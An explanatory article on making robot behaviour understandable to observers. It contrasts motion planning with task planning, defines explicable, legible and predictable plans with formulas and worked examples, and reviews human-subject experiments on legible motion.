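# Why task plans are harder to make understandable than robot motion, and how to learn what people expect

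## What does it mean for a robot's behaviour to make sense to someone watching?

People who watch a robot at work form a view of what it is doing and why. Research on interpretable robot behaviour is about how a robot can act so that an onlooker finds its actions sensible, recognises their purpose or can predict what it will do next. It draws on human–robot interaction and on automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions to reach a goal.

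An observer judges a robot against their own idea of what it can do and how it should do the job. In their survey *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) pointed out that what people expect is fairly easy to guess when a robot only has to get from one place to another, because they expect a short path. People's expectations can differ widely when a task involves many different actions, and researchers have tried to learn them from people's reactions to what the robot does.

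### Motion plans and task plans

Suppose someone asks a household robot to darken a room. The robot can lower the blinds, switch off the lights, or block the sun by standing in front of the window. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues used this example in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017), one of the first attempts to make task plans understandable to people.

Whichever option the robot takes, it needs a motion plan, which is the path it moves along. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) defines this path in the robot's configuration space, which has one dimension for each joint or direction of movement that the robot controls. Each point in this space specifies the robot's whole posture and position. The motion plan is a continuous line through the space from the robot's present configuration to one that counts as having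 arrived. Every configuration along the line must meet some constraint, in the simplest case that the robot does not collide with anything. In the bright room, a motion plan might take the robot from the door to the window through the gap between the sofa and the table.

A task plan is a sequence of discrete actions, such as "go to the window, lower the blinds". It specifies only what each action requires and changes, not the curve of the path or the bending of the arm. The two levels still depend on each other. In Garrett and colleagues' kitchen example, a robot has to put a pot on a particular burner where a kettle is standing. Changing how the arm moves won't solve that problem, so the robot needs a different task plan, which starts with moving the kettle. An observer's impression of the robot also depends on more than its path. Zhang and colleagues noted that a robot crossing a room with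 a cup leaves a very different impression from one that follows exactly the same path with a knife.

### What a task-planning model contains

To find a task plan, the robot needs a description of the situation and its own abilities. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write this description as a list of five parts, $\langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$.

$F$ is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at the window" or "the blinds are up". A state is the set of facts true at a given moment. $A$ is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are facts that it makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects). $I$ is the initial state and $G$ is the goal, which usually specifies only a few facts and allows the rest to be either true or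 false. $C$ gives each action a positive cost, which may stand for time, energy or anything else the robot should save.

An action $a$ is possible in a state $s$ if all its preconditions are among the facts in $s$. Its result is the state

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{dels}(a)) \cup \text{adds}(a),$$

that is, the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. The action "lower the blinds" has the preconditions that the robot is at the window and that the blinds are up. It deletes "the blinds are up" and adds "the blinds are down" and "the room is dim". If the robot starts at the door with the blinds up and the lights on, it cannot lower the blinds at once, because one precondition fails. It must go to the window first. After both actions the room is dim, and that is all the goal requires; the lights may stay on.

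A plan is valid if carrying it out from the initial state leads to a state where the goal holds. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. Several plans can be optimal. Most planners read such models in a standard language called PDDL. Persiani and Hellström (2026) chose it for *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* partly because roboticists already know it well.

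Suppose the robot uses 2 units of battery charge to get to the window and 3 to get to the light switch. Standing in the sun uses 1 unit, pressing the switch 3, and lowering the blinds 5, because the robot has to unfold a heavy arm. The optimal plan is then to go to the window and stand there, which uses 3 units in total.

### Whose model?

Most people would find that plan strange. To explain why, Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish three models. The robot plans with its own model, $M^R$. The person plans their own actions with $M^H$, a model of their own abilities and aims. The mental model, $M^R_h$, is what the person believes the robot's model to be.

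The person's own model and their mental model of the robot are easy to confuse. Someone who would lower the blinds themselves may still expect the robot to use the light switch, because they doubt that its gripper can manage a cord. A robot needs to estimate the person's own model to help them or keep out of their way, but it needs to estimate their mental model to predict how its behaviour will look to them. Persiani and Hellström describe estimating the mental model as second-order theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to ascribe beliefs and goals to others; here the observer ascribes a goal to the robot, and the robot estimates what the observer has ascribed to it.

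Now suppose the observer in the bright room knows the distances but thinks the robot's arm is as quick and easy to use as a human one. It has also never occurred to them that the robot might serve as a curtain, so their mental model doesn't include that action.

| Plan | Cost in the robot's model | Cost in the mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the window and block the sun | 2 + 1 = 3 | not a valid plan |
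| Go to the switch and turn off the lights | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Go to the window and lower the blinds | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The robot's optimal plan does not reach the goal in the observer's mental model, so the robot appears to drive to the window and give up. The plan the observer expects is the furthest from optimal of the three for the robot. In other cases, the robot may be unable to carry out the expected plan at all. Sreedharan and colleagues stress that a mental model describes expectations, so a plan drawn from it is not guaranteed to work for the real robot.

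In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues had the robot break the light bulbs. This might be its easiest option if it has trouble moving about and the observer doesn't know that. The Fetch, a real mobile robot that can carry objects, has to tuck its arms and crouch before it drives off. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that a lay observer may see no need for either action. In planning terms, the robot's model has a precondition for driving that the observer's mental model lacks, so both steps look unnecessary.

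The observer's model can differ from the robot's in ways other than missing actions, wrong costs and missing preconditions. Chakraborti and colleagues also mention the state of the world, the goal, what the observer can see, and how much calculation the observer can do. Even a person with a perfectly accurate mental model may therefore be puzzled by an optimal plan, if finding it takes more calculation than they can do in their head.

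A robot whose best plan would look odd can choose a less efficient plan that is closer to what the observer expects. Or it can keep its best plan and change those expectations by explaining where the observer's mental model is wrong, which researchers call model reconciliation.

### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

"Making sense" covers at least three properties, and the planning literature has a word for each.

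A plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer expects, given a goal that they know. Sreedharan and colleagues suppose that there is some measure $D$ of how much two plans differ, and let the explicability of a plan $\pi$ rise with

$$-\min_{\pi' \in \Pi} D(\pi, \pi'),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of expected plans. Only the nearest expected plan counts. An observer who would be happy with either the blinds or the light switch will not hold it against the robot that it did only one of them.

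Legible behaviour reveals to an observer which of several possible goals the robot is pursuing. Each action can rule out some goals or make them less likely, and the behaviour is more legible the less ambiguity remains. The simplest measure of ambiguity is the number of goals that still fit what the observer has seen, but it can also be measured using the probability of each goal. Sreedharan and colleagues extend legibility from goals to anything else in the robot's model that the observer may be unsure of.

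Behaviour is predictable when it leaves few ways for the plan to continue. The observer again knows the goal and has seen the opening actions. The predictability score is inversely proportional to the number of continuations that reach the goal in the mental model. If there are three such continuations and the robot's next action rules out two, the score triples.

All three are matters of degree, and a plan can have one without another. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with a robot that moves from cell to cell on a small grid and cannot go backwards. In one picture, the robot has a single goal, and the straight route to it is explicable. But the robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit the wall, so a detour may be better. To an observer who does not take the arm into account, the detour looks needlessly long and is therefore inexplicable. Once the robot has taken its first step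 along the detour, only one likely way of finishing remains, so the rest of its behaviour is predictable, though still not what the observer would have expected.

Another picture shows the reverse case, in which two routes are explicable but not predictable at the start. Three routes to the goal are equally short, so an observer who expects an optimal plan will find all of them explicable. The observer can identify one of them from the robot's first step. The other two share a first step, so the observer can't tell which one the robot has chosen until its second.

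A third picture shows three places the robot might be heading for. A route is legible if its first move reveals the destination, but not if all three destinations remain likely in its early stages. Legibility can also differ from explicability. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes an office manager who thinks a robot is delivering either coffee or mail, when it is delivering coffee. A path that is the best start to both errands is explicable, because it doesn't surprise the manager, but it isn't legible, because it doesn't show which errand the robot is on. A path that makes sense only for the coffee is both explicable and legible. Older definitions might rate a path that rules out the mail altogether as the most legible of all. Sreedharan and colleagues doubt this, because the manager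 may conclude instead that the robot is doing something the manager had not thought of.

Predictability concerns the remaining part of the plan, so it means little once the robot has finished. Legibility is mostly useful early on, since the final state often reveals the goal. Explicability also applies to a finished plan, but an observer's judgement can change as the robot acts. Later steps may explain one that seemed pointless, or may themselves seem odd after a sensible start.

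### Differences in terminology

Authors use these words differently, and "predictable" causes the most confusion. The term came into this literature from motion planning, where *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished it from legibility by the direction of the observer's inference. An observer who sees someone pour beans into a coffee grinder infers the goal from the action, while one who already knows that the person wants coffee infers the action from the goal. Legible motion helps the observer infer the goal, and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gave a formula for it. Predictable motion matches what the observer expects once they know the goal.

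That second definition is almost what task planners mean by "explicable". It doesn't address how many continuations remain possible. The motion-planning usage is still current. For example, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) defines predictability as matching what an observer expects for a known goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa compare legibility and predictability to handwriting. People write legibly when they make an effort for a reader, and predictably when they fall back on habit, as in a diary, and the results look different. Some other authors don't separate the two properties. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch, whom Dragan and Srinivasa cite as an exception, define legibility to include both expressing an intention and matching expectations.

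Zhang and colleagues use the words in yet another way. They assume that people understand a robot's plan by dividing it into subtasks, such as "collect" or "store". They call a plan explicable if an observer can easily say which subtask each action serves, and predictable if the observer can easily say which subtask comes next. They compare their predictability to legibility in motion planning. The comparison makes some sense, since in both cases the observer infers what the robot is working towards from what has happened so far. But in Zhang and colleagues' setting the person gave the robot its goal, so doesn't need to guess it. Chakraborti and colleagues call Zhang and colleagues' use of the two terms "somewhat confusing".

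Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that "transparent" planning, other authors' term, means the same as legible planning. Sreedharan and colleagues use "plan legibility" when an observer with a poor view of the robot is unsure which plan it is following, which is close to predictability. With any of these papers, it helps to ask what the observer is assumed to know already. If the observer is unsure of the goal, the property is usually legibility in the sense given above, even when it goes by another name.

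## How does legible motion manage with one rule about efficient movement?

The observer in the bright room had beliefs about what each of several actions requires and costs, and a robot could easily be wrong about any of them. A robot arm reaching for one of two bottles has to guess less about what its observer believes. Dragan and colleagues based their account of legible and predictable motion on a single assumption, that observers expect efficient movement. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action. Dragan and Srinivasa cite experiments in which infants show surprise at actions that don't fit a goal, and one in which six-and-a-half-month-old infants attributed goals to a humanoid robot.

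### From an expected path to a guess about the goal

To apply the principle, a robot needs a measure of efficiency. Dragan and colleagues use a cost $C[\xi]$, which gives a number to each trajectory $\xi$, meaning a path together with its timing. The lower the cost, the more efficient the movement looks to the observer. The cost might simply be the length of the path. The most predictable trajectory from a start $S$ to a goal $G$ is then the cheapest one:

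$$\xi^*_{S\to G} = \arg\min_{\xi \in \Xi_{S\to G}} C[\xi],$$

where $\Xi_{S\to G}$ is the set of all trajectories from $S$ to $G$.

An observer who thought only this trajectory possible would be baffled by the slightest wobble. Dragan and colleagues therefore assume that the observer regards the robot as noisily rational, so that costlier trajectories are possible but less likely:

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp(-C[\xi]).$$

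Each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. This exponential relationship comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the probabilities that require the fewest assumptions beyond what is already known.

Now suppose the observer doesn't know the goal and has seen the robot move from $S$ to some point $Q$. Bayes' rule says that the probability of a goal is proportional to its prior probability $P(G)$ times the probability of seeing this movement if $G$ were the goal. To calculate the latter, Dragan and colleagues take all trajectories from $S$ to $G$ and ask what share of their total probability belongs to those that begin with the observed piece:

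$$P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G) = \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}])\int_{\xi_{Q\to G}}\exp(-C[\xi_{Q\to G}])}{\int_{\xi_{S\to G}}\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to G}])}.$$

The integrals run over infinitely many trajectories. Since the cheapest ones contribute most, a standard approximation called Laplace's method replaces each integral with a constant times the contribution of the single cheapest trajectory. Write $V_G(X)$ for the cost of the cheapest trajectory from a point $X$ to $G$. The result is

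$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. For each goal, the formula compares the cost of getting there by way of $Q$ with the cost of having gone there directly. The less the robot has wasted if $G$ is its goal, the more probable $G$ becomes.

The cost of the movement so far, $C[\xi_{S\to Q}]$, is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and only the robot's current position affects the probabilities. The probabilities are the same whether the robot went straight to $Q$ or wandered in a circle first, although a real observer who saw it circle might wonder whether it was working properly.

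The legibility score is an average of the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}, \qquad f(t) = T-t.$$

$T$ is the duration of the movement. The weight $f(t)$ is greatest at the start and falls to zero at the end, when the hand is at the bottle and anyone can tell which bottle was the target.

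### Two bottles

The robot's hand starts at (0, 0), and the bottles are at (3, 4) and (−3, 4), each 5 units away and equally likely to be the goal. The cost is path length, as it is in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), which uses the same formula. The hand is reaching for the bottle on the right.

If it goes directly, it reaches (1.5, 2) after 2.5 units and has 2.5 units left to the right-hand bottle, for a total of 5, the shortest possible. The left-hand bottle is 4.92 units from that point, so the whole journey there would be 7.42 units instead of 5. The probability of the right-hand bottle is therefore $1/(1+e^{-2.42})$, or about 0.92.

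The hand could instead swing out to (2.4, 0.7), which is also 2.5 units from the start. This wastes 0.85 units if the hand is going to the right-hand bottle, but 3.83 if it is going to the left-hand one. The difference grows to 2.97 and the probability to about 0.95. The table also includes a path that starts exactly sideways. All three paths go straight to the bottle after the first 2.5 units.

| Position after 2.5 units | Probability of the right-hand bottle after 1 unit | After 2.5 units | Length of the whole path |
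|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2), direct | 0.69 | 0.92 | 5 |
| (2.4, 0.7), detour | 0.77 | 0.95 | 5.85 |
| (2.5, 0), sideways | 0.77 | 0.94 | 6.53 |

The detour's advantage is largest early on, when the score also weights it most heavily. Setting off sideways adds even more distance without making the motion any clearer.

The probabilities depend on how strongly the observer reacts to waste. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) divides the cost by a number $\lambda$ that represents inattention. With $\lambda = 2$, the direct route in the example gives only 0.77 after 2.5 units, and the detour gives 0.82. As $\lambda$ grows, both probabilities approach 0.5, which is the guess of someone who isn't watching.

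Goyal and colleagues point out that legible and predictable motion coincide when an efficient movement towards the true goal would make no sense for any other goal. In a corridor, for example, driving straight towards one end rules out the other. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the two also coincide when the goal is in the middle of a row. Any exaggeration would suggest one of its neighbours, so going straight is also the most legible choice.

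### How far to exaggerate

The formula scores a trajectory that already exists. To produce a legible one, Dragan and Srinivasa start with the predictable trajectory, represent it as a series of waypoints, and calculate which small shift of each waypoint would raise the score fastest. They then shift the waypoints and repeat:

$$\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i + \frac{1}{\eta}M^{-1}\,\overline{\nabla}\,\text{legibility}[\xi_i].$$

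Here $\overline{\nabla}$ is the gradient, $\eta$ controls the step size, and $M$ spreads each change over neighbouring waypoints so that the path bends smoothly. Dragan and Srinivasa use half the sum of squared velocities as the cost function, which favours smooth movement straight towards the goal. Over many repetitions, the path bulges away from the other object. They didn't program in this exaggeration, which animators have long used to make a character's intentions clear.

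The closer together the two objects are, the more the path has to bulge. The optimiser may also move the hand closer to an obstacle than people would expect, if that makes the goals easier to tell apart. And it can get stuck in a local optimum, a trajectory that no small change improves, even though a very different one would score higher.

A worse problem is that the optimiser may never stop. For two goals and the squared-velocity cost, Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the gradient keeps pushing every waypoint away from the wrong goal, however far out it already is. The legibility score can keep rising while the movement becomes absurd. The formula divides all the probability between the listed goals, so it can't account for an observer deciding that the robot has broken down or has a goal that isn't listed.

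In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), the remedy is a trust region, a limit on how inefficient the trajectory may look:

$$C[\xi] \le \beta.$$

When a step would exceed the limit, the optimiser corrects the step so that the cost stays at $\beta$ and searches for the most legible trajectory with that cost. In the example with the bottles, a limit of 6 would permit the detour but not the sideways start. The limit only keeps the robot away from movements for which the model of the observer is likely to be wrong; it doesn't correct the model.

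### Tests with observers

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to test whether observers agree with the scores. Participants watched slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two objects placed close together. The character was a dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a human. Each character had a direct trajectory, which scored higher on predictability, and one that swung out to the side, which scored higher on legibility. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the two matched. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew which object the character was reaching for.

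The direct trajectories matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The exaggerated ones helped people identify the goal sooner, scoring 6.75 on a measure that rewarded early correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for direct motion and 2.5 expected from random guessing. Both effects were small, with the choice of trajectory explaining about 2% of the variation. The difference in predictability was clear for the dot but absent for HERB. For the human, Dragan and Srinivasa count the result as support, but the published p-value of 0.28 would not be significant, so it may be a misprint.

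A second experiment varied the trust region. Each participant saw the dot follow either the predictable trajectory or one of six optimised for values of $\beta$ that doubled from 10 to 320. The 320 participants gave 297 usable responses. Every trajectory with a $\beta$ of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and average legibility peaked at a $\beta$ of 40. The trajectory explained about 20% of the variation this time.

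Beyond 40, legibility stopped rising but didn't fall significantly, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to. They noticed that people watching the most exaggerated movement mostly answered either almost immediately or at the end, so the experiment could have missed confusion in between. To check, they showed another 90 people the first half of a trajectory and asked them to identify the goal and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Confidence in a wrong answer counted against the trajectory.

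Confidence was higher at $\beta = 40$ than for either the predictable trajectory or $\beta = 320$. People who saw the most exaggerated trajectory were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. The paper reports a p-value of 0.45 for the drop in confidence between 40 and 320, but its test statistic, 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom, would normally give a p-value of about 0.02. The "neither object" result has no such discrepancy and is more direct evidence that too much exaggeration makes people abandon the assumption the formula depends on.

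### Arms with many joints

HERB's exaggerated trajectory was at least as predictable to participants as its direct one. To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, so that the hand would follow two straight segments. A third imagined it pushing against the other object for support.

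None of these people expected HERB to waste effort, but they disagreed about what its body could do, and therefore about which movement would be efficient. The principle of rational action may well hold for all five, but a robot can't use it without knowing how each of them judges efficiency.

An arm also has more than one kind of shortest path. The path that changes the joint angles least may take the hand on a roundabout route. Zhao, Shome and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, compared five kinds of movement on Baxter, a robot with two seven-jointed arms. Thirty people sat near the real robot and turned a pointer towards whichever of 15 cups they thought it was reaching for. They took longest to get close to the right answer when the arm followed the shortest path in joint angles. The hand's path and the direction it pointed were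 better guides. So a planner that minimises joint movement is efficient in a way that means little to the person watching.

A robot can try to learn the observer's cost from demonstrations. In inverse optimal control, a person shows how the robot should move, and an algorithm searches for a cost that makes those movements better than the alternatives. According to Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, this is practical in spaces with few dimensions but intractable in spaces with many. With ten possible values per dimension, a point on a flat floor has 100 possible positions and an arm with seven joints has ten million, even before counting the paths between them. Dragan and Srinivasa mention two ways to shrink the problem. The algorithm can look for a cost that makes each demonstration better than similar trajectories, rather than all trajectories, or it can consider a restricted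 set of trajectories from the start.

For robot arms, Dragan instead adapts the demonstration. The robot takes a movement that the person has shown it and fits it to a new start and goal, changing it as little as possible according to a chosen measure of difference between trajectories. This may produce movement that the person expects, but it doesn't provide the costs that the legibility formula needs to compare goals. Dragan also tried to change people's expectations by familiarising them with the robot's movement.

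Even a known cost can be difficult to use, because the optimiser needs $V_G$, the lowest remaining cost, for every goal at every waypoint. With squared velocities, $V_G$ has a simple formula. With obstacles and many joints, each value may require solving another planning problem. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that rough approximations may be good enough, since an error in $V_G$ only matters if it changes which movements people find legible.

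### What the observer can see

The methods so far assume that the observer can see exactly where the robot is. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, drops this assumption. A swing to the right that is obvious from above may be hard to notice from the side, so their method projects the trajectory and the goals onto the observer's 2D view and calculates the cost there. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher up, so the optimiser exaggerates the motion upwards when the robot is reaching for that bottle.

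Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with seven joints, using 189 responses for a side view and 89 for a view from an angle. People picked the right goal 20% of the time when trajectories were optimised for an observer who sees everything, and 44% of the time when they were optimised for the person's own view, so most guesses were still wrong. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that from some angles the robot might also have to move its head and torso. In an earlier test with a moving dot whose path was exaggerated upward, several people thought the dot had changed its mind when it came down again near the end.

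They also considered objects that hide part of the movement. Exaggerating motion that the observer can't see has no benefit, so their planner exaggerates only the visible parts. In one test it moved a dot past a small window in the obstruction, where people could see it, and this made the goal significantly clearer to the 94 participants.

Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, applied a similar idea to robot waiters, placing the revealing part of the route where a particular customer could see it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers several observers with limited views, and both motion that is easy to read and motion that is deliberately hard to read.

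### Do curves really help?

The formula favours a curved path when two goals are close together, but experiments with real and simulated arms have not always supported this. Zhao and colleagues included an exaggerated curve among the five movements they tested on Baxter. People recognised the target fastest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed towards the cup, and second fastest with the curve. Zhao and colleagues suggest that exaggeration, which had worked with two targets, confuses people when there are many. This fits Dragan and Srinivasa's case of the goal in the middle of a row. However, the difference between the curve and the straight line was not significant in any of Zhao and colleagues' statistical comparisons, so their results are better evidence that the curve didn't help than that it did harm.

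In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) asked 14 participants to reach for one of two bottles. In one part of the experiment, which came either first or last, participants tried to show an observer, through movement alone, which bottle they were reaching for. When communicating, they took about 750 milliseconds instead of 650 and opened their hand to its widest earlier in the movement. They often changed their grip, but they seldom visibly exaggerated the path except when one bottle partly blocked the other.

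Kebüde and colleagues then built these cues into videos of a simulated arm and asked 30 people to guess the target as early as they could. The score was the fraction of the video a person needed before guessing correctly, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better.

| Cues in the robot's movement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.63 |
| Slower movement and a changed grip | 0.46 |
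| Slower movement, changed grip, earlier hand opening and exaggerated path | 0.44 |

Exaggerated motion made people worse at guessing when used alone, but not when the grip also changed. The videos had a single viewpoint with poor depth, and the arm always exaggerated horizontally. Nikolaidis and colleagues' results suggest why this could fail. A robot that ignores the observer's viewpoint can easily exaggerate in a direction the observer misreads.

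Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, compared several ways of generating arm movement and found that how well each did relative to the others depended on the robot arm and the measure of success. In Dragan's thesis, people working alongside a robot did best with legible motion, followed by predictable motion and then by motion planned only to reach the goal without collisions. Legible and predictable motion differed less from each other than predictable motion did from the collision-avoiding kind. Most of the benefit seems to come from moving in a way people can follow, and exaggeration adds a little more.

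In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) tested ten published scoring formulas. They made a fixed set of arm movements by hand, asked people to guess the goal from part of each one, and checked whether the formulas ranked the movements in the same order as the guesses did. In the first test, 640 people watched videos of a real arm with three possible targets. Correlations between formulas and guesses were mostly around 0.5 in size. Clip length may explain part of this moderate agreement, since people guess better when they have seen more of the movement.

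The second test had 102 participants and used a simulated arm and three viewing angles. Dragan and colleagues' formula rated a straight movement as more legible than another movement that people read better. The test compared only two movements, so this is a single wrong ranking. But it shows that the dispute over curves involves two problems, because people don't always read exaggerated motion well and the formula doesn't always identify the motion they do read well.

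This is a reason to be cautious about newer methods not yet tested with people. Several use diffusion models, which learn from examples to turn random noise into a plausible movement. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticizes an earlier one, Legibility Diffuser, for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports good results for a system with adjustable legibility, but only in simulated reaching and without human participants. *Through the Clutter* (2024), by contrast, had people watch a real robot among many objects, because earlier evaluations had mostly used uncluttered scenes.

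### Showing the right kind of intention

Legible motion can be worth some delay. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot control an arm together, and the robot moves to show which goal it has inferred from the person's input. Users who can see that the inferred goal is correct can let the robot do the rest. Legible motion reduced their effort by 27% but increased the average task time from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds.

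A person walking towards a robot in a corridor, however, may not care where it is going. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a robot drove in the opposite direction. Each person encountered five versions of the robot. One made its destination clear, which in a corridor meant driving straight ahead. Three showed which side they would pass on. One of these chose the side in advance, and the other two adapted it to the person's movements. The fifth version was not designed to be legible.

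Participants rated the robot that signalled its destination least competent, at 4.62 out of 9. The adaptive versions scored 5.66 and 5.75, while the version with a fixed passing side and the version without legibility both scored 5.05. People also sped up and slowed down most abruptly around the robot that signalled its destination. One participant complained that it had ignored where they were.

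People walked more smoothly with the robot that fixed its passing side in advance than with the destination-based version, but they didn't rate it significantly higher. Adaptation therefore seems to explain much of why the other two versions made a better impression. When Goyal and colleagues asked whether people could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was going, they found no significant difference between the versions. In a second experiment, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

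## Why does the efficiency rule fail for task plans, and where does it still work?

Despite its problems, the efficiency rule gives a motion planner a starting point. A robot that knows nothing about the person watching can still assume that they expect a fairly short, direct movement. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) argued that task planners have no such starting point. People share a common-sense model of motion, roughly that things move in straight lines where they can, so a motion planner can treat the observer's model as fixed and easily measure how far a movement strays from the expected one. For tasks in general, Kulkarni and colleagues wrote, there are "no such widely accepted intuitive human models".

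Chakraborti and colleagues make the same argument in their survey and add that a motion planner doesn't need to represent the observer's preference for short paths separately. Task planners have had to either learn the observer's model from people's feedback or assume it is identical to the robot's. Neither paper directly compares how much people agree about motion with how much they agree about tasks. The argument is based on how the two kinds of problem differ, which a small example can show.

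### Two efficient ways to darken a room

Take the bright room again, this time with the three options in the earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper. The robot can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Robot and observer both know about all three options, and agree that any of them would darken the room. But the robot has a worn motor, which makes driving cost four times as much as it should. It also happens to be standing within reach of the bulbs, and its designers never gave it a cost for damage. With invented numbers, the robot's model looks like this:

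| Plan | Driving | Handling | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the blinds | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Switch off the lights | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Break the bulbs | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The observer doesn't know about the motor, and minds a great deal about the bulbs:

| Plan | Driving | Handling | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the blinds | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Switch off the lights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
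| Break the bulbs | 0 | 3 | 20 | 23 |

The robot breaks the bulbs, but the observer expected it to switch off the lights. Neither was irrational, because each picked the lowest-cost plan in their own table. Allowing for noisy rationality doesn't remove the mismatch. If each plan's probability is proportional to $\exp(-\text{cost})$, as in the motion formula, breaking the bulbs has a probability of 0.88 under the robot's table. Under the observer's table, the probabilities are 0.73 for the lights, 0.27 for the blinds and less than one in a billion for the bulbs.

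Now suppose that a robot with the same worn motor only has to drive to the window. Every route has four times its normal cost, so the shortest route still has the lowest cost, and an observer who doesn't know about the motor will predict it correctly. An error that multiplies every cost by the same number doesn't change which option is best. In the task plan, the worn motor raises the cost of two options but not the third, because breaking the bulbs involves no driving.

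Telling the observer about the motor would not end the disagreement. Their totals would become 9, 5 and 23, and they would still expect the robot to use the switch. Adding the damage to the robot's model would work, since the robot would then use the switch too. Repairing the motor would also work, since it would bring the robot's totals down to 3, 2 and 3. The repaired robot would behave sensibly even though its model still didn't include damage, and someone who watched it for months might conclude that it took care not to break things.

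The example also shows that the two models can differ without the observer being wrong. The observer is wrong about the motor, but most people would say the robot is wrong about the bulbs.

### Why people's models of tasks differ

An onlooker can't see much of what makes a task plan efficient or inefficient. They can see how long a path is, but not how hard it is for a gripper to hold a cord. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated moves. These moves may be optimal for a car that senses and steers better than a person, but a passenger who assumes the car's abilities match their own will think it reckless.

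The robot can't see what the observer believes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the observer's model may differ from the robot's in any way, including in what it represents. Someone watching a rover gather boxes may think only that it is collecting something, without caring which box, while the rover's model lists every box and location.

Norms and side effects also influence what people expect. In Kulkarni and colleagues' second example, a robot has to deliver a drink and an electronic device. Carrying both on one tray saves a trip, but the drink may spill on the device. Their observer model for this task gives risky actions like this a higher cost, so the expected plan is to make separate trips. Chakraborti and colleagues mention a household robot that doesn't vacuum while elderly residents are asleep. A designer can express these considerations as costs or constraints, which in a sense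 makes the expected plan efficient again. But the robot can't work out from the layout of the house how much it matters to ruin a device or wake a resident.

A robot can move exactly as an observer expects while following a plan the observer doesn't expect, as when it crosses the room with a knife instead of a cup. A score that depended only on the path would be the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a robot can't make its plans understandable by considering motion alone, because different task plans can produce identical motions.

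Even a robot that knew the observer's model perfectly would need a way to measure how far its own plan was from the expected one. For two paths, it can measure the gap between them at each moment. Task plans can be compared in several plausible ways, but each can miss differences that people care about. Kulkarni and colleagues compare a car that signals left and then makes three small moves to the left with one that makes the three moves and then signals. Both plans contain the same actions, so a measure that only checks which actions occur would put the distance between them at zero, even though signalling after the lane change makes no sense to other drivers. Comparing final states can fail too. A robot can dim a room by switching off the lights or by breaking the bulbs, and the broken bulbs may be one of only a few facts that differ between the final states. Because the order of actions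 matters, a plan can also look better or worse as it grows, which makes it harder to search for a good one.

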